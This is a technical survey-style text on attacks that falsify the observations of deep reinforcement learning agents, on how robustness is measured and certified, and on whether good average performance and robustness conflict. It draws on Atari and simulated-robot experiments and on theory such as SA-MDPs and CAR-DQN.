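| Critic-based | A reading that leads the policy to an action with a low estimated value | The policy's network and the value estimate (the "critic") from its training |
| Maximal action difference (MAD) | A reading that changes the policy's action as much as possible | The policy's network |
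| Robust Sarsa (RS) | The same as the critic-based attack, but using a value estimate trained for the attack | The policy's network and trial runs |
| SA-RL | The lowest return over the whole episode | Many trial episodes with their rewards, but not the network |
| PA-AD | The lowest return over the whole episode, by learning which direction of change does harm and then taking a gradient step that way | The policy's network and many trial episodes |

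The MAD attack ignores reward, and a large change of action may do little damage. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can often reach a similar long-term return by another route. The critic-based attack considers reward, but its critic assumes that the policy will see true readings from the next step onwards. The critic may also be inaccurate for actions that the policy rarely takes. Robust Sarsa replaces the critic with a value estimate that is less sensitive to small changes in action.

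SA-RL and PA-AD plan ahead, so they can accept a small loss now to bring the robot into a position from which it will fall. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, robust Sarsa made two simulated robots stop moving, which left them with a small positive return. The learned adversary made them run backwards, and their returns became negative.

Even so, the learned adversary is sometimes noticeably weaker than an optimal one. One Walker2d policy with memory scored 1,523 against the learned adversary and 1,259 against the robust Sarsa attack. An optimal adversary would have reduced the score to 1,259 or lower. Researchers therefore run several attacks and keep the lowest score.

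### One policy under all six

Li and colleagues report these average scores for policies they trained with ordinary PPO. The budget was 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

| Test | Hopper | Share lost | Walker2d | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,081 | – | 4,662 | – |
| Random noise | 2,923 | 5% | 4,628 | 1% |
| Critic-based | 2,035 | 34% | 4,584 | 2% |
| MAD | 1,763 | 43% | 4,507 | 3% |
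| Robust Sarsa | 756 | 75% | 1,062 | 77% |
| SA-RL | 79 | 97% | 719 | 85% |
| PA-AD | 823 | 73% | 336 | 93% |

SA-RL reduced the Hopper policy's score to 79 points, with a standard deviation of only 2 over 50 episodes, so the attack did not depend on a favorable start. Random noise with the same limit on each number lowered the score by 158 points, which is less than the clean score's standard deviation of 638 across episodes. Testing with random noise alone would therefore have suggested that the policy is robust to errors of this size.

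The lowest of the six attacked scores on Hopper is 79, so the worst-case score is at most 79. The other five scores show what an attacker with less knowledge or less computing time could do. The average of all six, about 1,400, is not a meaningful measure of robustness.

On Walker2d, three quite different tests all show the policy losing almost no return, but each overstates the worst-case return by more than 4,000 points. They share the weakness of looking only one step ahead. Relying on a single attack is also unsafe, since SA-RL did by far the most damage on Hopper and PA-AD did the most on Walker2d.

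### Choices that change the verdict

A robustness score depends on both the attack budget ε and how the change is measured. The six tests limit the largest change to any single coordinate. An alternative is to limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, which Zhang, Duan and colleagues describe as the more common choice for physical states. If d coordinates each change by ε, the Euclidean length is ε√d, which is 1.58 for Ant, with 111 coordinates and ε = 0.15. A Euclidean budget of 0.15 would therefore permit only far weaker attacks, though a table would list both budgets as "ε = 0.15".

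The type of limit also determines whether an adversary gains by concentrating the disturbance on some of the inputs. Zhang, Duan and colleagues disturbed a four-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards. The robot wobbled but arrived when they spread the disturbance evenly over all its inputs. It ran into hazards and never reached the goal when they concentrated a disturbance of the same total length on the inputs that cover the area in front. Concentration doesn't help if the limit applies to each coordinate separately, because disturbing one input less doesn't allow the adversary to disturb another more.

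Researchers must also choose whether to report the return under attack or the share of return lost. Li and colleagues trained one Ant policy directly against worst-case attacks, and its return fell by 4 per cent under attack, from 1,709 to 1,648. Another policy, trained with a milder adversary, lost 44 per cent, falling from 5,024 to 2,825, but it still earned more than the first both with and without an attack. The percentage also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, fell from 5,048 to −213, a loss of 104 per cent. If every episode included a 5,000-point bonus, the same behaviour would be a loss of 52 per cent.

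Training the same algorithm on the same task from different random starting points produces some policies that are much more fragile than others. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each method, and Li and colleagues trained 17. Because learned adversaries take a lot of computing time, both groups ranked the policies by their scores under faster attacks and tested only the median one against the learned adversaries. That policy may not be the median under the learned adversaries. The standard deviations in both papers describe 50 episodes of one selected policy, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

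The two papers themselves give an idea of that. Both tested ordinary PPO on Hopper with a budget of 0.075.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,167 | 3,081 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 2,923 |
| Learned adversary (SA-RL) | 636 | 79 |

The two policies have nearly equal clean returns. Random noise reduced one policy's return by 34 per cent and the other's by 5 per cent, but under the learned adversary the first policy lost less than the second. Differences in the code or in the search for adversaries may have contributed to this, but a reader who saw only one of these columns could not tell how much the results vary between tests.

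A median also hides bad runs. If five runs give worst-case scores of 3,000, 2,900, 2,800, 200 and 100, the median is 2,800 and the mean is 1,800. The median describes a typical run well, but a company that trains a single policy has a 40 per cent chance of getting a fragile one. Listing all five scores would show this risk and take only one line.

Zhang and colleagues trained between 100 and 200 adversaries with different settings for each selected policy and reported the lowest score. A wide search is right, since a weak one makes the policy look more robust than it is. But the lowest of many noisy averages is partly low by chance. Suppose 200 equally good adversaries each play 50 episodes, with a standard deviation of 500 points per episode. Each average then has a standard error of about 70 points, and the lowest will typically fall almost 200 points below the true value. Running the adversary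 that produced the lowest score again on fresh episodes removes this bias.

Of the choices made in measuring robustness, whether the attacker adapts to the defence most often reverses the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO on Hopper with a policy trained against the critic-based attack.

| Attack | Ordinary PPO | Trained against the critic-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 2,755 |
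| Critic-based | 1,464 | 2,681 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,219 |
| Learned adversary | 636 | 291 |

The defended policy lost less than 3 per cent under the attack used in its training, and it kept its lead over the undefended policy under the robust Sarsa attack. Those two tests alone would have supported recommending the defence. But an adversary trained against the finished policy reduced its score to less than half that of the undefended policy. Zhang and colleagues also gave the adversary a memory whenever the policy had one, so that a more complex defence did not face a simpler attacker.

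A robustness result is hard to use if readers don't know the attacker's budget, the norm used to measure it, or whether it applies to each step or to the whole episode. Readers also need the return without an attack alongside each return under attack, the spread in results between training runs, and a description of how thoroughly the researchers attacked the trained policy.

### Blurs, shifts and rotations

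All six tests use one kind of threat model. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, instead tested changes that a loose camera or poor image compression might cause. She trained policies on five Atari games and altered every screen in the same simple way. The changes, none of which requires knowledge of the policy, were a median blur over a square of 3 or 5 pixels, a rotation of 1.4 to 5 degrees, a shift of at most 2 pixels in each direction, a change of brightness and contrast, a slight change of perspective, and compression artefacts.

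For comparison, she used the Carlini–Wagner method, a standard optimised attack that searches for the smallest change to the screen that makes the policy switch to another action. It needs access to the policy's network and a lot of computation for every frame. The table gives the loss of score, averaged over ten runs, on the same scale as for her earlier patterns, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the score fell to the lowest possible.

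| Game | Optimised attack | Brightness and contrast | Blur | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| JamesBond | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Riverraid | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| TimePilot | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

In BankHeist, the policy averaged 2 points with the picture rotated by 1.4 degrees and 15 points under the optimised attack. The differences in JamesBond and TimePilot are less certain because several of those figures have standard errors of around 0.2.

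Korkmaz also measured how different the altered screens look, using a neural-network measure that approximates human judgement. In JamesBond, Pong and Riverraid, all the simple changes looked smaller than the optimised one. In BankHeist and TimePilot most did, but blurring looked larger.

These results do not show that the simple changes are as damaging as a worst-case attack. The Carlini–Wagner method minimises the size of the change rather than the return, so a stronger adversary might have done more damage in JamesBond. The simple changes also exceed the usual budgets. If a white ball on a black screen moves by one pixel, some pixels at its edge go from black to white, the largest possible change. A person hardly notices this movement, but a guarantee for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel does not cover it.

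Korkmaz then repeated the tests in BankHeist and Pong on policies trained with SA-DDQN and RADIAL, two methods meant to make policies resist attacks. At the sizes in the table, nearly every change ruined nearly every policy, so most of these comparisons are uninformative. The clearest difference favoured robust training. Blurring in BankHeist caused a loss of 0.003 for SA-DDQN and 0.98 for the ordinary policy.

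The evidence against robust training came from varying the size of the changes to the image. Ordinary policies held up better than adversarially trained ones over a wide range of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression settings. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made the adversarially trained policies collapse almost completely but had a negligible effect on the ordinary ones. If the pixels run from 0 to 255, as is usual, that is between 1 and 8 per cent of the range.

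Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial training protects policies against fine patterns but makes them more vulnerable to coarser ones. A uniform change of brightness is the coarsest possible pattern. The explanation fits her earlier finding that the smallest effective attacks on adversarially trained policies use lower spatial frequencies. Her stronger claim, that such training makes policies less robust in general, rests on only two games and two training methods, and the blurring result in BankHeist counts against it.

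In these experiments, which policy does better depends on whether the screen is blurred or brightened. This undermines the idea that robustness is a single quantity, because a policy that beat another under one disturbance would then beat it under all of them. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later found more direct signs that robustness is not a single quantity. She computed the directions of change that most quickly weaken a policy's preferred action. Robustly trained policies still had such directions, but they differed from those of ordinary policies and fluctuated more over time.

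Taking the minimum return over a list of disturbances would give a single number, but that number would depend on the list. In BankHeist and Pong, small rotations alone brought the ordinary policy and both robust ones to the lowest possible score or very near it, so a list that included rotation would rate all three as equally bad and hide the difference under blurring. Worst-case return is well defined only for a given policy and threat model, so calling a policy robust has no definite meaning unless the threat model is specified.

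### Certificates

Better attacks can keep appearing after a policy is in use, and each one lowers the upper limit on its measured robustness. A certificate holds against every attack within its threat model, including those not yet invented.

The simplest guarantee covers one decision. CROP, a method by Wu and colleagues from 2022, averages a policy's action values over many noisy copies of a reading. It then uses the margin between the best and second-best actions to calculate how far the reading could move without changing the choice. If that distance is at least as large as the adversary's budget for every reading in an episode, the attacked episode is identical to the undisturbed one and has the same return. A guarantee for 99 per cent of readings is much weaker, because the adversary can attack at an unprotected step and the policy may then be in states that the calculation did not cover.

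Certificates for the return itself usually rely on smoothing, which means that the policy adds random noise to each reading before it acts. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and an adversary shifts one reading by a distance δ. The policy then sees noise around a slightly different centre. The two bell curves largely overlap, and the part that does not overlap, called the total variation distance, is

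2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If returns always lie between 0 and 100, the shift can lower the expected return by at most 100 times this amount. For σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.1 the distance is 0.197. A smoothed policy with a clean return of 80 therefore has a certificate of about 60, and the calculation never looks inside the policy's network. With σ = 0.5, the return could fall by only 8 points. Heavier noise usually lowers the clean return, however, so the certificate improves only if the extra noise costs less than about 12 points.

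An adversary normally disturbs more than one reading. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2021 that such an adversary can be converted into one that uses its whole budget on the first reading, according to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026). The calculation for a single shift then covers the whole episode, as long as the budget limits the total disturbance across all steps.

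That condition makes these certificates hard to compare with the six attacks, which may use their full budget at every step. If an adversary shifts each of 1,000 successive readings by 0.05, the total shift has a Euclidean norm of 0.05 × √1000, or about 1.6. For σ = 0.2, the two bell curves then barely overlap, and the certificate falls to zero, which is still correct but gives no information.

Earlier work certified the expected return. Li, Panda and Xiang extended this to a risk-sensitive return, which for a random return X is

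(1/β) log E[exp(βX)] ≈ E[X] + (β/2) Var[X]

A negative β penalises variation in return. A policy that always earns 10 and one that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability have the same expected return, but with β = −0.1 the second scores about 5.7.

The method finds a lower limit by letting a hypothetical adversary choose from a larger set of probability distributions than any real adversary could produce. Enlarging the set makes finding the minimum a convex problem, which a standard solver can handle. The resulting limit is valid but may be lower than necessary. Because the method estimates returns from a finite number of simulated episodes, the certificate holds with 99 per cent confidence. The method also assumes that the adversary disturbs only the first reading.

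Li, Panda and Xiang trained policies with different degrees of risk aversion for three tasks: landing a spacecraft, balancing a pole on a cart, and deciding when to repair a machine. Risk-averse training generally gave higher certificates than ordinary training, especially for large budgets. This held even when they certified the plain expected return. In the landing task, the certificates rose as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The paper reports no attacks on these policies, so the gap between the certificates and the policies' performance under attack is unknown.

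The formula for total variation may partly explain why risk-averse training helps most at large budgets. In the landing task σ was 0.05, so the distance is already 0.68 for a shift of 0.1 and 0.95 for a shift of 0.2. At distances this large, the certificate depends almost entirely on the policy's worst episodes, which risk-averse training improves.

In the repair task, a machine wears out through ten levels. A repair costs 2 at any of the first nine levels, but 5 at the last, where it is compulsory. The best policy waits until wear reaches a threshold and then repairs. If the threshold is the ninth level, an adversary that makes the machine look one level healthier than it is can delay the repair until the last level. Risk-averse training lowers the threshold, so the same false reading delays the repair but leaves some margin before the last level. With too much risk aversion, the policy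 repairs a machine that is nearly new, and the cost of needless repairs lowers the certificate again.

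## Whether one policy can be best with and without an adversary

In the repair task, a lower threshold saves money when an adversary shifts the readings but wastes money when the readings are accurate. Theorists have given opposite answers on whether tasks must force such a choice. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that a policy that is best from every state under attack may not exist. A later group proved that the ordinary optimal policy is also best under attack, given a condition that the group considers almost always satisfied. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the adversary. The dispute is over how often the later group's condition holds.

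### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues call their model of manipulated observations the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). For a fixed policy π, the lowest value that an adversary can force from state s by choosing readings from the perturbation set B(s) satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The false reading ŝ enters only through the policy's choice of action.

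The paper's example has three states and two actions. The agent can stay in its current state or move to the next one (S1 to S2, S2 to S3, S3 to S1). The reward is 1 for moving from S1 and for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. (The paper's transition table conflicts with its worked values; the rules given here match the values.) The discount factor is 0.99, so an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 100. The adversary may report any of the three states at any time.

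| Policy | Adversary | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | Absent | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | Present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | Either | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | Either | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | Either | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with 90 per cent probability | Either | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The first policy is optimal without an adversary. Under attack, it observes S2 whenever it is in S1, so it stays there and gets no reward. If it starts in S2 or S3, it observes S1, so it moves on and gets no reward. The other four policies ignore the reading, so the adversary cannot affect them. The last policy does not appear in the paper, but the same equation gives its values, which are higher than those of the coin toss from every starting state.

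Six of the eight deterministic policies use both actions, and the adversary can reduce the value of each to zero by always showing a reading that triggers the wrong action. The other two are "always stay" and "always move". If the agent starts in S1, the coin toss beats all eight. Zhang and colleagues state the general result more cautiously, saying that in some SA-MDPs no deterministic policy can match a particular randomised policy from every state. This can't happen in an ordinary decision process. Randomising helps here because the agent can get the same reading in states that need different actions. An agent that always stays never leaves S1, but one that moves a tenth of the time soon does.

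Their second theorem is that a memoryless policy that is best from every state need not exist. In the example, a policy must stay after every reading to earn 100 from S2 and S3, because if it sometimes moved after a reading, the adversary would show it that reading. But always staying earns 0 from S1, where the coin toss earns 50. In an ordinary decision process, the designer can choose the action for S1 without affecting what happens in S2. Here the choice can affect S2, because the adversary can make the agent use its S1 action there.

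The theorem concerns policies that are best from every state at once, and a designer usually needs less than that. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extends the model to several agents and reaches the same non-existence result. It then averages the worst-case value over the possible starting states and proves that some policy maximises this average whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite. In the three-state example, the best such policy depends on where the agent starts. If all three starts are equally likely, it is "always stay", with an average of 66.7. If the agent always starts in S1, it is to stay about 90 per cent of the time. A policy with the highest worst-case return therefore does exist here. The evidence of a conflict is in the first two rows of the table, where any policy that earns 100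 from every state without an adversary earns nothing with one.

That conflict looks less severe if the agent has a memory and sees its rewards. It can stay once and check whether it received a reward. If it did, it is in S2 or S3 and should keep staying. If not, it is in S1, so it should move once and then stay forever. This policy earns 99 from S1 and 100 from S2 or S3, whatever the adversary displays. Zhang and colleagues leave history-dependent policies to future work. But a deployed policy often receives no reward signal, and in a video game the score may be part of the screen that the adversary alters.

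The adversary in the example is also unusually strong, since its readings need not resemble the true state. The conclusion still holds for a weaker adversary that can only confuse S1 with S2 and must report S3 correctly. The ordinary optimal policy still earns nothing from S1, and a policy that earns 100 from S2 must still stay whether the reading is S1 or S2, so it never leaves S1 if it starts there.

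### An adversary that cannot change the best action

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that such cases are rare. Their starting point is the optimal action value Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with no adversary. The best actions in s are those with the highest Q*. They define the intrinsic neighbourhood of s as the permitted readings that call for the same best actions:

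B*(s) = {ŝ in B(s) : the actions with the highest Q* are the same in ŝ as in s}

In the three-state example, B*(S1) contains only S1, while B*(S2) and B*(S3) both contain S2 and S3. An adversary restricted to these sets could only swap S2 with S3, which does no harm.

The paper proves its main result with an operator on action values, but the result also follows from a short argument.

1. Without an adversary, there is a policy π* that takes a best action in every state, and no policy earns more from any state.
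2. Every reading in B*(s) has the same best actions as s.
3. If the adversary must choose from B*(s), π* therefore takes a best action for the true state at every step, and its attacked return equals its clean return.
4. No other policy can earn more under attack, because the adversary may always report the truth, and π* already earns the most when it does.

The ordinary optimal policy, π*, is then also the optimal robust policy. It is deterministic, needs no memory, and is best from every state. Robustness does not reduce clean return, and trained policies must be fragile because training fails to reach π*.

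The steps are correct, but the result depends on the restriction in the third. An adversary that may not change the best action cannot use exactly those false observations that would hurt π*. The 2024 paper assumes that B*(s) equals B(s) in every state, which is a claim about the task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, instead build the restriction into the definition of the adversary and argue that the resulting model differs negligibly from the original SA-MDP. In both cases, the result applies to real attacks only if states where B*(s) is smaller than B(s) hardly matter.

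### How rare the exceptions are

Both papers support this premise with a theorem that locates the exceptions. Every state in which a permitted reading can change the best action is within ε of either a tie, where two actions are equally good, or a jump, where Q* is discontinuous and the best action changes. If Q* is continuous, any path from a region where steering left is best to one where steering right is best must cross a point where both are equally good.

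From this, Li and colleagues conclude that the exceptions take up a volume of about εᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions of the state. For small ε and large d, this is practically zero. But they prove this estimate only when Q* is continuous and the number of tied states is finite. For complex tasks, they only remark that the set of ties can be viewed as empty.

That remark is hard to accept for a continuous task. Ties form the borders between regions with different best actions. In a plane, such a border is a line, which a finite number of points cannot form. So with two or more dimensions, the proven bound covers only tasks in which a single action is best everywhere, apart from isolated ties. The 2024 paper's assumption is similarly restrictive. If all states within ε of each other share their best actions, then so do the neighbours of neighbours, and in a connected space the same action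 is best everywhere, so a policy would not need to observe anything.

With a real border, the exceptions form a strip on both sides of it, and the strip's volume is proportional to ε. In a unit square with ε = 0.01, the states within ε of a single tied point fill 0.04 per cent of the area, while those within ε of a straight border from one side to the other fill 2 per cent. A jump in Q* has the same effect, because the strip around the line where it occurs has area even though the line itself has none.

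In many dimensions, the strip can fill most of the space. Suppose the best action depends on whether a screen is brighter than medium grey on average. The Atari agents in these papers see 84 × 84 pixels. If each pixel's brightness is a random number between 0 and 1, the average over 7,056 pixels is almost always very close to one half. Changing every pixel by 1/255 can then reverse the best action on about 75 per cent of all possible screens.

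Only a tiny, widely spaced selection of the possible screens appears in real games, so neither this percentage nor εᵈ is very informative about real games. The relevant quantities are how often a policy visits the exceptional states and how much it loses there.

The car on the bend shows why volume can be misleading. The policy that hugs the wall steers towards it when the car is more than 30 centimetres away and away from it when the car is closer. A false reading of up to half a metre can change that decision only when the car is within 80 centimetres of the wall. This strip covers 8 per cent of a road 10 metres wide, but the car drives the whole bend inside it because the shortest line runs there. Policies with a high clean return often operate close to a limit in this way.

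An adversary can also cause large losses in states that the policy rarely visits. A robot may reach a fork in the road only once in a thousand steps, but if one branch ends in a ravine, the adversary can send the robot into it by attacking at that step alone.

A better argument for the optimistic view than volume is that two actions are almost equally good near a tie, so confusing them loses little value. Suppose that moving a distance ε changes the value of any action by at most Lε. An agent that takes the best action for a reading that is off by at most ε then loses at most 2Lε at each step, and at most 2Lε/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99, an error of 5 centimetres, and values that change by at most 1 point per metre, the total loss is at most 10 points. Where Q* changes slowly, the ordinary optimal policy is therefore nearly optimal under attack, even if the attack constantly changes which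 action it chooses.

This protection disappears at a cliff edge. For a walking robot one pace from the edge, another step forward might be worth 100 points if there is ground in front of it and 0 if not. L is then very large or infinite. The robot can stay well back from the edge, but doing so gives up clean return on every trip if the path along the edge is shorter.

The premise also fails when the best action depends entirely on fine detail. In the betting game with 900 weak cues, an adversary with a budget of 0.2 can reverse the best guess on more than 99 per cent of observations, so nearly all states are exceptional. If the adversary had to stay inside the intrinsic neighbourhood, it could not reverse the best guess, and the game would show no trade-off.

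### Evidence from trained policies

Li and colleagues support their assumption with pairs of screens from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. In each pair, an attack has changed the action of an ordinary trained network, but the ball or the traffic is clearly in the same place, so the best action should be the same. They also trained policies for four games with CAR-DQN, a method that penalises the largest errors on nearby readings. The table compares these policies with ones trained by the ordinary algorithm, DQN (deep Q-network). The attacked figure is the lower of a policy's scores under two attacks with a budget of 1/255 per pixel.

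| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, attacked | CAR-DQN, no attack | CAR-DQN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 | 0 | 1,350 | 1,347 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 | 0 | 49,398 | 47,526 |

This is good evidence that average performance and robustness conflict little or not at all in these games at this attack budget. Without attacks, one policy scores about as well as the ordinary policy or better, and it keeps nearly all of its score under attack. Stronger attack methods might lower the attacked scores, but provably no attack within this budget can change the chosen action on 97 to 99 per cent of frames in three of the games and 76 per cent in RoadRunner. The higher scores without attacks are weaker evidence that robustness helps, because CAR-DQN started from a trained ordinary policy and trained for another 4.5 million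 steps.

The result makes sense for these games because objects such as balls and trucks are drawn in strong contrast, so moving one changes some pixels by far more than 1/255. An adversary limited to changing each pixel by 1/255 cannot make one game situation look like another, so an ideal policy could ignore the adversary's changes.

Results at larger budgets are less clear. In RoadRunner, under one of the two attacks, the same CAR-DQN policy scored 28,588 at 3/255 and 15,592 at 5/255. Part of this loss comes from the policy, because one trained with RADIAL still scored 42,162 at 3/255 under the same attack, though it fell to 23,248 at 5/255. Both policies were trained only for the smaller budget, so the scores do not show whether a better policy could have avoided the loss.

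Li and colleagues extended the experiments to simulated robots, training with a version of PPO and reporting each policy's lowest return under the six attacks described earlier. The HalfCheetah policy's return fell only from 5,053 without an attack to 4,860 with one. The return fell from 5,029 to 3,099 on Ant and from 3,711 to 1,652 on Hopper. On Walker2d it fell from 4,755 to 4,303, but this was the best of three settings of one training parameter, and the other two gave attacked returns of 1,098 and 1,362. Because the results depend so much on tuning, the losses on Ant and Hopper may well come from training, and they don't prove that the tasks themselves force a trade-off between performance with and without an adversary.

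The robot experiments do not test the theorem either, because it assumes a finite number of actions. A robot's motors accept any force within a range, and the best force usually changes slightly with every slight change of posture, so the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state may contain almost nothing except the state itself. If robustness on HalfCheetah requires little loss of average performance, the more likely reason is that slightly wrong forces reduce the return only slightly, as in the bound for slowly changing values.

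### When the conflict is unavoidable

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) notes that when an adversary changes only observations, any loss comes from the agent choosing a poor action. Its analysis uses the candidate states that could have produced a reading r, which are all the states s for which B(s) contains r.

When there are finitely many states and actions, a memoryless policy can keep the full optimal clean return under every attack, from every starting state, if and only if each possible reading has an action that is best in all of its candidate states. If every reading has such an action, the policy can take it and always act optimally. If some reading has none, any action the policy takes there is wrong in at least one candidate state, and the adversary can show the reading in that state. Some loss is then unavoidable because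 the disturbance has hidden information needed to choose the best action.

Even if some loss under attack is unavoidable, a designer may not have to sacrifice clean return to limit it. For example, in a simple game, a lamp on the screen has brightness 104 when the prize is behind the left door and 100 when it is behind the right door. Both cases are equally likely, and the correct choice earns a reward of 1. The adversary can change the brightness by up to ε.

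| Budget ε | Highest possible worst-case return | Highest worst-case return with a perfect clean return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 or more | 0.5 | 0 |

With a budget of 1, the adversary cannot make the two screens look alike. With a budget of 2 or 3, it can show a brightness of 102 for both, and no policy can guarantee more than 0.5 on average. But a brightness of 102 never occurs without the adversary, so the designer can choose any action for it without lowering the clean return. A policy that goes right at a brightness of 100 and left at 101 or above has a perfect clean return and, at these budgets, the highest possible worst-case return.

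With a budget of 4, the adversary can show 100 when the truth is 104 and 104 when the truth is 100, so a policy that always trusts the lamp is always wrong under attack. To guarantee a return of 0.5, a policy must treat the two readings alike, and then it also wins only half the time without an attack. Policies between these extremes lose a point of clean return for every point they gain in the worst case.

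For memoryless policies, the two goals therefore conflict when protecting against a disguise requires a different action on a reading that also occurs naturally. This happens in the betting game, where the attacked cues look like ordinary cues for the opposite answer. It also usually happens in continuous control, where any reading that puts the car near a border may be true or may be faked by the adversary.

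Memory can remove part of the conflict by ruling out candidate states. A car that was two metres from the wall a tenth of a second ago cannot be touching it now, whatever the sensor reports. But if the sensor has been wrong by the same half metre since the start of the trip, its earlier readings are consistent with the latest one and don't reveal the error.

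## Why training tends to deliver one or the other

Some tasks have no inherent conflict between average performance and robustness. In Pong, for example, one policy can be best both with and without an adversary that changes each pixel by up to 1/255. Ordinary training still produced a Pong policy that lost every point under attack. In a 2024 paper on Q-learning, Haoran Li and colleagues argue that ordinary training minimises the wrong kind of error. In later work on policy optimisation, Li and colleagues argue that training directly against the strongest adversary can get stuck on policies that are robust but earn little.

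### Small average errors and large hidden ones

DQN, the algorithm behind the Atari policies, learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The true values are unknown, so training checks whether the estimates agree with each other from one step to the next. The estimate for an action should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state, which is

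(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

The Bellman error at state s and action a is |(TQ)(s, a) − Q(s, a)|. Only the true optimal values Q* have zero error everywhere. The 1-norm of the Bellman error is, up to a constant factor, its average over all states and actions, and the infinity-norm is its largest value. DQN minimises an average that weights each state by how often the agent visits it.

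Suppose a car on a clear road 10 metres wide reads its position to the nearest millimetre, which gives 10,000 possible readings. It makes one decision, either to drive on, which earns 1, or to stop, which earns 0, wherever the car is. With no later steps, the Bellman error is the difference between the reward and the estimated value. Two networks estimate the value of stopping correctly but differ on the value of driving on.

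| Reported position | Number of readings | Reward for driving on | Network A's estimate | Network B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mm, 1,500 mm and so on up to 9,500 mm | 10 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Every other reading | 9,990 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average error | | | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Largest error | | | 2 | 0.2 |

Network A's average error is a hundred times smaller than network B's. It stops at only ten readings, so its clean return is 0.999. But every position on the road is within half a metre of one of those ten readings, so an adversary that can shift readings by up to half a metre can make the car stop every time, and the worst-case return is 0. Network B is slightly wrong everywhere but always drives on, so its return is 1 with or without the adversary.

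Network B is safe because its largest error is less than half the difference in value between the two actions, which is too small to change which action has the higher estimate. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. In the task they construct, a value function can have an arbitrarily small average error and choose a wrong action in almost no states, yet every state has a reading within ε of it that triggers a wrong action. If the largest error is small instead, the vulnerable states shrink to little more than a strip of width 2ε around the border where the best action changes.

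A small Bellman error is useful only if it keeps the estimates close to Q*. For the largest error it does, because

largest error in Q ≤ largest Bellman error / (1 − γ)

The paper proves that no such bound holds in general when the average Bellman error replaces the largest one. The bound based on the largest error does hold, but it is loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, a largest Bellman error of 0.01 guarantees only that each estimated value is within 1 point of its true value, so the chosen action is certain to be the best one only where the best action's true value exceeds every other action's by more than 2 points.

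The theorem shows that a fragile value function with a tiny average error exists, not that DQN finds one. A trained network is also unlikely to have ten isolated spikes like network A. But with many inputs, a network can be fragile without such spikes, because a rare region can still be close to almost all other observations. In the betting game, the observations on which the averaging agent guessed wrong made up only 0.13 per cent of ordinary bets, but the adversary could reach such observations from nearly all the others.

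### Training on the worst nearby reading

CAR-DQN, the training method that Li and colleagues derive from this argument, replaces the error at the true reading with the largest error at any permitted reading. For each recorded step i, with state sᵢ, action aᵢ, reward rᵢ and next state s′ᵢ, it computes

eᵢ = max over ŝ in B(sᵢ) of |rᵢ + γ max over a′ of Q̄(s′ᵢ, a′) − Q(ŝ, aᵢ)|

where Q̄ is an older copy of the network that training updates only occasionally. It then minimises a weighted sum of the errors in a batch, with weights proportional to exp(eᵢ/λ). A small λ puts nearly all the weight on the largest error, and a very large λ gives a plain average. With λ = 1 and errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2, the last gets 69 per cent of the weight.

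For network A, the search finds an error of 2 from every position on the road, so the loss is 2 even when averaged over positions. In ordinary training the loss would be 0.002, which would put almost no pressure on the network to correct the ten bad readings.

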